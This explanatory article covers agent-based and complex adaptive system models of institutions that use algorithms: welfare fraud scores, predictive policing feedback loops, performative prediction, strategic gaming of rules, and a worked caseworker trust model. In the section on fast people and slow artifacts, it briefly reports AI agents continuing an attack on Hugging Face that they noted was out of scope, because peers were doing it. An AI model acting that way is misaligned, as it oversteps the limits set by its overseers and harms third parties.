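# Complex adaptive system models of people, organisations and algorithms, and their use in diagnosing value misalignment

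## What is being modelled, and what the models are for

Most complex adaptive system models of institutions are computer simulations in which people, organisations and algorithms respond to one another over time. Researchers use them to study what happens after an agency, court or market starts using an algorithm, particularly why the results can conflict with a value such as fairness or safety even when the algorithm works as its designers intended.

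Suppose a welfare agency buys a risk score that ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent. On old files, the score picks out fraud better than the agency's investigators did. Once it is in use, some investigators begin to ignore the flag after a few flagged claims turn out to be honest. Others stop reading unflagged files closely, since nobody will blame them for missing fraud that the score also missed. A manager sets a weekly target for flagged cases closed. After a year, the agency recovers about as much money as before and accuses more people wrongly, even though the score has not changed and is still as accurate on the old files.

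In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) use a fictional case of a fraud-detection algorithm in a welfare agency to argue that an algorithm can satisfy a fairness metric while the agency still treats people unfairly. Much depends on factors that an audit of the algorithm alone would miss: whether civil servants have room to depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent.

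### Sociotechnical systems

The agency, its staff, its claimants, its rules and the fraud score form a sociotechnical system, meaning people, organisations, technical artifacts and their environment treated as one interacting whole. An artifact here is a technical component that makes or informs decisions, such as the score or an algorithm that ranks search results.

*The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) traces the idea to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, began field studies in the newly nationalised British coal industry. Productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a seam where the men had organised themselves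 into small groups that swapped roles and shifts with very little supervision, much as miners had done before mechanisation. Output was high and absenteeism was low. Trist concluded that the equipment and the social organisation should be studied together, because performance depended on how well the two fitted.

A later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, measured this by comparing two coal faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed a single team, rotated through the tasks and shared their pay equally. After adjustments for geology and the poorer haulage at the conventional pit, the conventional face reached 78% of its estimated potential output and the single team 95%. Absence was 20.0% of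 possible shifts on the conventional face and 8.2% on the other.

Problems arose on the conventional face even though no group was failing at its own job. The cuttermen were paid by the yards they cut, so they did not mind leaving some coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton, and they gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who moved the equipment on the next shift. About 32% of all time at the face went on work outside the main tasks. Trist and colleagues estimated that most of this, 25% of all time, was work that one group had made for another.

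They warn that the comparison covers only one pair of faces, which is enough to establish the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. The single team had also selected its own members and worked under a different pay agreement, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rotation from the effects of pay or of who chose to join. Both faces used the same cutting technology, so that does not explain the gap.

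### Complex adaptive systems and agent-based models

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting agents that change their behaviour in response to one another, so nobody can predict how the whole system will behave by studying each agent separately. For example, a city may widen a highway, but the extra room attracts new drivers and the congestion comes back.

Emergence is the appearance of a pattern in a whole system that no single agent put there. The extra work on the conventional coal face was emergent because no miner set out to waste a quarter of the team's time.

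In a feedback loop, a system's output alters its later input. If the welfare agency mainly investigates claims that the score flags, most of the fraud it finds will be among those claims, and this will look like evidence that the score was right.

An agent-based model is a simulation in which each agent follows its own rules and the overall pattern arises from their interaction. A model of the welfare agency might contain two hundred simulated investigators, each with a caseload, a degree of trust in the score and a rule for revising that trust after every case. The modeller runs it for a simulated year and counts the wrongful accusations, because no equation in the program gives that total directly. The economist Thomas Schelling built a similar model with coins and graph paper in 1971, and found that households which only wanted some neighbours of their own kind could end up in sharply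 segregated neighbourhoods.

Writers on AI safety sometimes apply the term "complex adaptive system" to a neural network itself. The interacting components are then the network's weights and layers, which adjust to one another during training, and the worry is that the trained network may acquire goals that nobody gave it. The analogy is disputable because a single artificial neuron is not an adaptive agent in the way that a driver or a firm is. Models of institutions do not depend on this analogy, because the system they describe is the whole institution. The artifact in such a system can be as simple as a one-page checklist of risk factors, so long as the people who fill it in adapt to it.

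### The RAND proposal of 2020

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, proposed using such models for questions of value. Their paper, *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020), describes value alignment as the problem of designing systems that achieve their specific objectives while staying in line with society's broader values. They criticise researchers for mostly examining artifacts one at a time, as in MIT's Moral Machine, a project that collected the public's moral intuitions about isolated machines in contrived scenarios. In practice every artifact fills some role in a sociotechnical system, and they argue that even a set of perfectly aligned artifacts does not guarantee an aligned system.

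Osoba and colleagues' main tool is the decision pipeline, the chain of decision points a case passes through in an institution. It can be drawn as a network in which nodes are decisions and edges carry the outcome of one decision to the next. They consider a rough map sufficient if it helps explain a problem, since the true structure is likely to be dense and very hard to elicit.

They illustrate the pipeline with the criminal justice system of the United States:

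- **Pretrial detention.** The Public Safety Assessment, a score built on data from some 300 jurisdictions, informed the choice between detention and release. Three states and dozens of local jurisdictions elsewhere were using it when they wrote.
- **Sentencing.** Virginia brought in a risk instrument in 1994 to divert the lowest-risk 25% of offenders away from prison, and developed another in 1999 to pick out those at highest risk. A high-risk score could as much as triple a sex offender's sentence.
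- **Treatment in prison.** Pennsylvania sorts new inmates into low, medium and high risk. Those above the low group may face further assessment and a treatment plan before parole comes into question.
- **Parole and probation.** In the first half of the twentieth century Ernest Burgess and others drew up tables that predicted success on parole from such things as work history, marital status and breaches of prison rules.

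The decision points form a chain, so a change at an early one alters who reaches the later ones and what record they bring. An auditor who examines only the parole score takes the people being scored, and their records, as given.

Osoba and colleagues list several uses for such a map, including deciding where an algorithm might help and planning corrections after something goes wrong. The most important use for diagnosis is credit assignment, which means working out which part of a system is responsible for an overall result. They say this requires at least a rough idea of how the decisions connect.

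The claim about perfect artifacts rests on two cases. In one, child-welfare caseworkers overrode an improved risk tool's recommendations more often than its accuracy seemed to justify. The other comes from simulations in which predictive policing software learns from the crimes found by the patrols it assigns. These cases are enough to show that a good component does not guarantee a good outcome, but they give little support to any stronger claim. In the child-welfare case, the reasons for the overrides were still under investigation when the results were published.

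A sceptic could also reject the claim by arguing that a tool was never perfect if it provokes its users into bad overrides or learns from data it has skewed. The dispute is then about what an artifact's specification should cover. If it has to cover every human reaction to the artifact, perfect parts do make a perfect whole. But nobody can then check a part without also studying the institution around it, which is close to what Osoba and colleagues were asking for.

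Later work extends the argument to interacting AI systems. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not generally compose, because individually aligned systems can form a harmful group, and an aligned group can still do harm when it operates among institutions and changing incentives. He cites several experiments with groups of AI agents as support, but concedes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The strong form of his claim therefore still rests more on reasoning than on a direct test.

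Großmann warns that if any harmful outcome can be called "misalignment" after the fact, the term explains everything and cannot be tested. System-level value misalignment should therefore mean only that outcomes of the whole system violate a value the modeller named before running the model, whether or not any single component is at fault. Osoba and colleagues leave the choice of values to philosophy and anthropology.

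Complex adaptive models are one of five items on the paper's research agenda. The others are barriers to passing decisions between machines and people, redress for people harmed by imperfect artifacts, models of regulation, and compromise among stakeholders who disagree about values. In four sentences, the paper describes systems that combine adaptive people and organisations with "relatively static artifacts", notes that they can be hard to predict, and calls for principled ways to simulate them. The paper is five pages long and reports no model or simulation of its own. It also acknowledges that research programmes that begin with a system map, including its own, often fall back on using the map to choose the next single algorithm to audit.

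### Fast people and slow artifacts

The phrase "relatively static artifacts" describes a useful modelling assumption. An investigator at the welfare agency can change how she treats the score after one bad morning, and the agency may need months to rewrite its guidance. The scoring rule changes only when someone installs a new version, which could take years. A modeller can therefore hold the artifact's decision rule constant and let only the people and organisations change. This helps with diagnosis, because if outcomes drift while the rule stays the same, the cause must lie with the people, their organisation or the incoming cases. The assumption also explains why a test before deployment goes out of date, because it measured the artifact among people who had not yet adapted to it.

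Kudina and van de Poel similarly describe older sociotechnical systems as made up of technologies, human agents and institutions, by which they mean formal or informal social rules. In their account, these systems learn only through their human agents. They argue that with AI the technical side can learn too, so they add artificial agents and technical rules that regulate how those agents interact. This is too sweeping as a description of everything called AI, because a pretrial score that its developers fitted once to past cases does not learn from the defendants it later rates.

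Algorithms adapt when their owners retrain them on fresh data. When a police force feeds each week's crime reports back into its prediction software, the software changes about as fast as the patrols do, and each adapts to the other. A drift in outcomes is then not enough to show that the people have changed.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, weaken the assumption in a different way, because their behaviour can shift within a single task without retraining. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents noted in their output that the attack was outside the intended scope, but they carried on. One agent's stated reasons included "task impossible, peers doing it". Because an agent's behaviour can change with what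 other agents do even while its language model's weights stay fixed, it is better modelled in the same way as the people in the system.

### Situational awareness and diagnosis

Osoba and colleagues expected these models to bring better diagnostics and better situational awareness, and defined neither term. Situational awareness comes from research on human operators, much of it in aviation. The standard definition, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* attributes to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of their likely future state. (AI safety researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which is a separate subject.)

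At the welfare agency, perception would mean knowing how many flags the investigators overrode this month and how many accused claimants won their appeals. Comprehension would mean seeing that the overrides cluster in the one office with a weekly target. Projection would mean making a sound prediction of what would happen if every office adopted the target. A monthly report can supply the figures, but projection requires an account of how people will respond to a change they have not yet experienced. An agent-based model is one way to make that account explicit.

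Diagnosis means finding which interaction produces a bad outcome. The coal study shows how easily people inside a system miss it. Officials on the conventional face dealt with lagging work every day, yet over the years they had come to accept that level of output as natural. The undermanager blamed his trouble on the work groups' power to bid up prices. When the researchers pointed to how the team was organised, managers at first explained the result away as a special case, limited to faces that were near the end of their life and that nobody wanted to spend money on.

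The Tavistock researchers could support their diagnosis by comparing two coal faces that used the same machines but were organised differently. An agency with one score and one staff rarely has a second case to compare. A modeller can create one in a simulation by keeping the score and removing the manager's target, or by keeping the target and letting investigators learn what became of the claims they cleared. The modeller then compares the number of wrongful accusations in each version. The result applies to the real agency only to the extent that the simulated investigators behave like the real ones.

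## Mathematical results on feedback between people and algorithms

Some models of people and algorithms are small enough to solve on paper, without a simulation. They leave out most of what happens in a real agency, but they make it easy to see which feature makes an outcome hard to predict. The effects of early accidents may be permanent, and a small difference between two groups may grow. People may react to a prediction and so make it wrong, several algorithms may keep making each other's predictions wrong, and people may spend money or effort to get past a rule they know about.

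Part of this unpredictability is due to chance and would remain even if the modeller knew every rule in the system. The rest comes from not knowing quantities such as how strongly people react, which nobody can measure until the algorithm is in use.

### Early accidents in predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the feedback loop in which predictive policing software learns from crimes found by the patrols it directs. In the simplest model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day she picks one at random, with a probability equal to its share of all recorded crimes. Her chance of finding a crime there equals the area's true crime rate, which stays constant, and nobody else reports crime. Ensign and colleagues decide in advance that success means each area's share of the police matches its share of the crime.

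This model is a version of the Pólya urn from probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. If a share x of the balls is red, the next ball she adds will be red with probability x, so on average the share stays where it is, with no tendency to return to one half. Single draws matter less as the urn fills. One extra red ball takes an urn with one ball of each colour from 50% red to 67%, but hardly changes an urn with a thousand of each. The share therefore settles at a level that depends mostly on the early draws.

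If the urn starts with a red balls and b black ones, the long-run share is a random draw from the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1)

With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, and there is a one in five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With ten of each, A's share falls between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. With a hundred of each, that range narrows to 43% to 57%.

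The crime rate does not appear in this formula because it affects only how fast the urn fills. If uneven patrols in the past left 60 records in A and 40 in B, A will get 60% of the patrols on average from then on, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime. This is an example of path dependence, in which a long-run outcome depends on early and possibly accidental events. An officer who chose her area by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the two crime rates are equal.

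### How a small difference grows

Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so that A has 47.6% of the crime. The next recorded crime is in A with probability 10x / (10x + 11(1 − x)), which is slightly less than x, so A's share drifts downwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that it falls to zero whatever the starting records, so all the patrols end up in B.

That result describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. On the average path, A's records grow as the 10/11th power of B's. If each area starts with ten records, A's share falls to about 40% after the police have recorded some 1,400 crimes, but reaches 10% only after about 350 billion. Early luck moves the share by roughly 11 percentage points in a typical run, so over a realistic period it matters about as much as the difference in crime. If a force discards its old records, the drift appears sooner because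 the urn stops growing.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback, since they come in from both areas wherever the officer goes. Suppose discovered crimes have weight w in the data and reported crimes have weight 1 − w, and that residents report crime at the true rates. Discovered crimes then pull the patrols towards B while reports pull them back towards the true split. The share of A settles where the two effects cancel:

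w(λ_B − λ_A) · x(1 − x) = (1 − w)(λ_A + λ_B) · (s − x)

Here λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates and s is A's true share of the crime. If κ stands for (1 − w)(λ_A + λ_B) divided by w(λ_B − λ_A), the solution is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

With crime rates of 10% and 11%, this gives:

| Weight of discovered crimes | κ | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | – | 47.6% |
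| 0.5 | 21 | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 37.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 9.0% |
| 1 (discovered crimes only) | 0 | 0% |

Equal weights do little harm in this example only because the two crime rates are close. With rates of 10% and 30%, equal weights give A 17.7% of the patrols, although A has 25% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues point out that feedback distorts a forecast most when crime rates differ, which is also when police have most to gain from the forecast.

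Their correction filters the data without changing the software. When the officer finds a crime in A, she records it with a probability equal to B's current share of patrols, and she does the reverse for crimes in B. If A gets 90% of the patrols, she drops 90% of the crimes she finds there and 10% of those she finds in B. The chance of adding a record is then λ_A · x(1 − x) for A and λ_B · x(1 − x) for B. These chances are in the same ratio as the crime rates, so the urn settles at the true 47.6%. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Reported crimes don't need this filter, but the police must count them at full weight in the area the officer did not visit.

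The researchers also tried the correction in a simulation of Oakland. It requires the police to know how likely each area was to get a patrol and to distinguish discovered crimes from reported ones. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate. If areas A and B have equal crime but officers are twice as likely to notice an offence in A, the corrected urn gives A two thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues concede that crime reporting is noisy and skewed, and that the correction may fail if this assumption doesn't hold.

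### Predictions that change what people do

In the urn model, patrols change what the police record but not how much crime there is. In other settings, a prediction can change the outcome itself. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives a general theory of what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model on data the model has influenced.

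Let θ be the numbers that specify a model, and D(θ) the population that results when an institution acts on that model's predictions. The model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error on D(θ) of all available models. Retraining on fresh data from D(θ) then gives the same model.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a video platform that predicts watch time and places videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes because of its quality, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes through better placement. If the platform predicts θ minutes, people watch for 10 + εθ minutes on average.

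With ε = 0.5, a prediction of 10 minutes is correct until the platform acts on it. People then watch for 15 minutes, so a prediction fixed at 10 is wrong by 5. If the platform keeps retraining, its prediction moves to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and settles at 20, where it matches the viewing time it produces (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20). With ε = 1.2, retraining gives 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on without limit. Real viewing time is limited by the hours in a day, so the response must stop being linear at some point, but retraining will not settle before then.

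Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the population shifts when θ changes by one unit. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one population into the other. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction; γ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. For squared error both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the video example. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

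Slow convergence can be mistaken for stability. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the usual practice of stopping retraining once the updates fall below a chosen size. With ε = 0.95, the stable prediction for the video is 200 minutes, and each update covers a twentieth of the remaining distance. A platform that stopped when an update came to half a minute would still be about 10 minutes short.

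A stable model is also not always the most accurate. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 points for every point added to the forecast. A forecast of 62.5% is stable, because the chance is then exactly 62.5%. But a forecast of 66.7% has the lowest expected squared error, even though the chance is then only 63.3%, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An institution that cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to push people towards predictable outcomes.

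In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an institution can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, no matter how its predictions influence the data. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For instance, the bank may correctly predict a default that its own interest rate helped to cause.

### When people react strongly or abruptly

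The convergence theorem assumes that people's behaviour changes smoothly with the model, but many institutions act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff may get extra help, so their actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. In the extreme case, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then produces predictions that alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists.

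Farina and Perdomo get round this by averaging over many models. They consider a no-regret learner, one whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. An institution that picks at random among the models such a learner has produced is stable as a whole, however people respond. Stability here means only that the learner's own data give no reason to switch to another model. In the extreme example, a learner that predicts the average of all past outcomes will hover around one half. Its predictions are off by about half every time, but no fixed prediction would have done better on the same outcomes.

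Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ rises even slightly above 1, the problem is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result applies to squared error and a population that responds linearly to the model, when the model has many parameters with limits on their values.

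Hardt is more optimistic about strong feedback. He adds a penalty on large predictions, which divides each update by 1 + δ. For the video with ε = 1.2 and a penalty of δ = 0.5, retraining settles on a prediction of 33.3 minutes. People then watch for 50 minutes, so the prediction stays almost 17 minutes too low. But Hardt argues that if feedback is equally strong for every video, all the predictions shrink or grow by the same factor, which preserves the ranking by quality. This is enough for a platform that only needs a ranking, but not for an agency that has to forecast its caseload. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a strong penalty can remove the meaningful stable points.

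Hardt also shows how to estimate the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining, which would help with diagnosis. In the runaway example, the predictions 10, 22 and 36.4 rise by 12 and then by 14.4, and the ratio 14.4/12 equals the feedback strength, 1.2. The method fails if something else changes between retrainings. Suppose ε is really 0.5, but the video's own appeal rises from 10 minutes to 11 before the second retraining. The predictions are then 10, 15 and 18.5, and the estimate is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

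A pilot project may not reveal the strength of the feedback either. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. They also find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it.

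### Several algorithms learning at once

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several learners that predict the same outcome and each influence it, as hedge funds do when they forecast a price that their own trades move. In their model, a prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, much as in the minority game, where players win by making the less popular choice. Each learner adjusts its model in steps of size η, and L is the combined influence of all the learners.

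If the learners update in small enough steps, they settle on a stable point that is also the most accurate one. But for any fixed step size, the system becomes chaotic when the learners' combined influence exceeds a level that Piliouras and Yu call the carrying capacity. Adding learners can take the system past that level, and so can a single learner with enough influence.

In their simulation, one number p between 0 and 1 describes a learner's model, and each round replaces it with

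p / (p + (1 − p) · exp[20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)])

The update leaves p unchanged at 0.7 and moves other values towards it, but it overshoots if η or L is large. With η = 0.05, p stops settling at 0.7 once L passes about 8.5. If L = 14 and p starts at 0.2, its next four values are 0.998, 0.838, 0.394 and 0.985. Piliouras and Yu found that the swings persisted when the learners had only noisy data.

Their theorem is about Li–Yorke chaos, in which there are uncountably many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. It does not show that a typical starting point is one of these. It also covers only models with two inputs and learners with the same step size, and the proof starts all the learners from the same model. Farina and Perdomo's result also extends to many learners, but it does not contradict the chaos theorem, because a mixture of models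 collected over many rounds can be stable while the current model still swings.

### People who pay to pass a fixed rule

People's responses can spoil the artifact even if it does not learn. Students do better at school when their parents own many books, so a school might admit students based on the number of books at home. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books. They model this as a game in which an institution publishes a rule and people then decide whether to change their data, at a cost, in order to pass. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected will change their data to be accepted if doing so costs less than 2.

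Suppose a lender's applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more deserve a loan. A loan is worth 2 to each applicant, and raising their score by a point costs them 0.1 without improving their ability to repay. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 50, applicants with true scores between 30 and 50 will raise their scores to reach it, so 20% of all applicants get loans they do not deserve. The paper's solution amounts to raising the cutoff to 70. Then only applicants with true scores above 50 find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, and the lender makes the right decision almost every time.

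To achieve this accuracy, the institution sets a cutoff that burdens some deserving applicants. Those with true scores between 50 and 70, a fifth of all applicants, must now pay to pass the test. The institution's payoff in the game counts only correct decisions, so this burden does not affect its choice of cutoff.

The lender also has to know the cost of gaming. If a point really costs 0.2, people will buy fewer than ten, and a cutoff of 70 turns away deserving applicants with scores between 50 and 60. If it costs 0.05, the same cutoff lets in everyone above 30. The lender cannot learn this cost from old records, because they date from when nobody had a reason to buy points.

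Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule from examples when the cost of a change is the difference in price between two states, as with books. For more general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a model of what it would cost spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate.

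They do not regard secrecy as a reliable alternative, since a rule's details can leak or outsiders can work them out from its decisions. Their model assumes that gaming leaves the underlying quality unchanged. If the children read the books and do better at school, the institution should want to admit some of the people the higher cutoff excludes.

### Whether real systems meet the assumptions

A proof applies to a particular police force or bank only if its assumptions hold there, which is an empirical question. The urn model, for example, assumes that an officer visits each area in proportion to its records. But Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol, the commercial software they set out to study, as sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predictions. An officer who always went to the area with more records would never visit the other one, so a single early crime could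 permanently determine where the officer goes. The correction would not help, because it needs every area to have some chance of a patrol.

The urn model also assumes constant crime rates, but patrols may deter crime. If they do, there will be less crime to find in the area with more patrols, which works against the runaway loop. Measuring the strength of that effect requires evidence such as the randomised trial of predictive policing in Los Angeles.

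Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same population whenever an institution deploys it. At the welfare agency, investigators who had lost trust in the fraud score after a run of false alarms would react to it differently than they did in the first week. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to populations that respond to the whole history of deployed models, but the extended result does not predict how the agency's investigators will respond.

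The reassuring theorem about retraining assumes that ε, the strength of a model's influence on the data, is small, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. Hardt argues that in real settings this influence is too large to treat as a minor error. To measure it, an institution would have to vary what its algorithm recommends and observe how people respond.

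## How to build an agent-based model of an organisation and its algorithm

An agent-based model can include things that the equations of the previous section leave out, such as a backlog of cases, staff turnover, or caseworkers who talk to each other about the score. The modeller has to write a rule for everything these agents do, and many of the rules are guesses because nobody has measured the behaviour. The modeller can find out which guesses affect the results by running the model with different rules.

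### Deciding what to include

Building the model starts with a question. Grimm et al. (2020), in *ODD Guidance and Checklists*, warn that a modeller whose only stated purpose is to "explore" a system cannot tell what the model needs to contain. They prefer to ask whether certain mechanisms can explain an observed pattern. At the welfare agency, one might ask whether caseworkers' reactions to false alarms can explain why two offices using the same fraud score act on very different shares of its flags.

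The modeller then draws the decision pipeline and keeps only the steps needed to answer the question. A claim arrives, the score may flag it, a caseworker may investigate, the agency accuses or clears the claimant, and the claimant may appeal. The modeller can answer the question about the two offices with just the flag and the caseworker's response, but would have to include the later steps to study wrongful accusations that survive an appeal.

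The modeller then defines the agents and the variables that describe their state, such as a caseworker's trust in the score. The score follows a fixed rule, and the simplest way to represent it is to assume that a constant share of its flags are correct. Running the real scoring rule on a set of case files takes more work, but it lets the model represent errors that fall more heavily on some claimants than on others, which matters if the value being studied is fairness.

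The modeller must also specify what each agent can see, how it reacts, and in what order things happen. The last step before the first run is to settle the outcome measures.

### A worked illustration

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each caseworker follows a flag, which means investigating the claim, with probability p. After a correct flag, p rises by 0.05, and after a false alarm it falls by 0.20. A caseworker who ignores a flag learns nothing from it. If a share a of all flags are correct, the expected change in p for each followed flag is

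0.05a − 0.20(1 − a) = 0.25a − 0.20

The average change in p is zero when 80% of flags are correct. It is −0.0125 at 75% and +0.0125 at 85%, so on average caseworkers come to rely less on the less accurate score and more on the more accurate one. In general, if p rises by u after a correct flag and falls by d after an incorrect one, the tipping point is at an accuracy of a = d/(u + d).

The drift does not tell the whole story, because p also moves by luck and has to stay between 0 and 1. A caseworker whose p reached zero would never follow another flag, and so would never find out that the score was right. Sooner or later every caseworker would have a long enough run of false alarms to get stuck there, unless the score was perfect. Suppose therefore that a supervisor makes everyone investigate at least one flag in twenty, which keeps p at 0.05 or above. This version is small enough to solve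 exactly:

| Correct flags | Average change in p per followed flag | Long-run share followed by a caseworker working alone | Long-run share followed by five caseworkers with one shared opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.0250 | 12% | 8% |
| 75% | −0.0125 | 17% | 10% |
| 80% | 0 | 29% | 31% |
| 85% | +0.0125 | 56% | 93% |
| 90% | +0.0250 | 85% | 98% |

The tipping point is blurred for a caseworker working alone. Even at 85%, a few false alarms close together can push p to its floor, and p recovers slowly because she then follows only one flag in twenty.

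How often she follows flags also depends on which results she sees. Suppose that someone else investigates the flags she ignores and tells her the results, and that she reacts to them as she does to her own. With the same score, which is right 85% of the time, she then follows 77% of flags instead of 56%.

The order of events can also matter. Suppose p is 1 and a caseworker follows five flags in a week, four of them correct. If the false alarm comes last, p ends the week at 0.80. If it comes first, p falls to 0.80 and then climbs back to 1. If she revises her opinion only on Friday, the five changes cancel out and p stays at 1.

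### When caseworkers influence one another

The last column of the table describes an office where five caseworkers pool their experience into one shared opinion. Each outcome then moves p by a fifth as much, up by 0.01 or down by 0.04. The tipping point is still 80%, but good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the average drift determines where the office ends up. A ten-point difference in accuracy now separates near-total disuse (10% of flags used) from near-total reliance (93%).

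If exactly 80% of flags are correct, an office's shared opinion has no drift and moves only by chance. For an office that started at 50%, the standard deviation of this movement is about 20 percentage points after 100 followed flags. Two offices with the same score and the same kind of staff can therefore differ for a long time simply because their early cases differed.

Influence can also move the tipping point. Suppose the caseworkers keep separate opinions, but gossip about false alarms and not about correct flags. If each false alarm also lowers p by 0.05 for four colleagues, the total fall in p across the office is 0.40 instead of 0.20, and the tipping point rises from 80% to 89%. The caseworkers would then stop using a score that is right 85% of the time.

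Caseworkers who never learn the true outcome may judge the score by whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) finds that agreement can be a good substitute for feedback, but distorts trust when the person judging and the adviser make the same mistakes. For example, a caseworker who is right 80% of the time will agree with an independent score that is right 90% of the time in 74% of cases. She will agree in every case with a score that makes all the same errors as she does, though it is right only 80% of the time.

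### Running the model and varying it

Most models are too large to solve exactly, so the modeller runs them many times with different random draws. *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy* (Tilbury, 2022) describes an economic model that produced three different paths for interest rates from identical starting conditions. Tilbury cites critics who worry that repeated runs of one model could lead to different policy recommendations. To compare two policies, a modeller can give both the same random draws, so that neither benefits from a lucky set of cases.

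The modeller also has to vary the quantities that nobody has measured. If a false alarm lowers p by 0.15 instead of 0.20, the tipping point falls to 75%, and if it lowers p by 0.25, the tipping point rises to 83%. An agency that doesn't know where its staff fall in this range cannot use the model to predict whether they will accept a score that is right 80% of the time.

Even the form of the rule may be wrong. *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025), which models whether people in a community accept a service, uses a smoother one:

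new trust = δ · influence + (1 − δ) · old trust

Here influence combines the benefit a person gets from the service with its fairness, and δ sets how quickly trust changes. Suppose caseworkers revised p this way, with an influence of 1 for a correct flag and 0 for a false alarm. For small δ, p would settle close to the score's accuracy, about 75% for the weaker score and 85% for the stronger one. The tipping point would disappear, because it depended on the assumption that trust moves in fixed steps. An agency would have to check that assumption against its own staff before relying on the result.

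### Describing the model with the ODD protocol

Another researcher should be able to rebuild a model from its description. The usual format is the ODD protocol, short for "Overview, Design concepts, Details". Ecologists introduced it in 2006, and social scientists now use it too. It has seven elements, which for the caseworker model would read roughly as follows:

| ODD element | Caseworker model |
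|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | Test whether reactions to false alarms can explain why offices with the same score follow different shares of flags |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Five caseworkers, each with a probability p; one score with a fixed share of correct flags; one time step per flag |
| Process overview and scheduling | A flag arrives, the caseworker follows or ignores it, the outcome of a followed flag becomes known, and p changes before the next flag |
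| Design concepts | Caseworkers see only the outcomes of flags they follow; whether a flag is correct is random; the office's overall reliance is emergent |
| Initialization | p = 0.5 for everyone |
| Input data | None |
| Submodels | Add 0.05 or subtract 0.20, then keep p between 0.05 and 1 |

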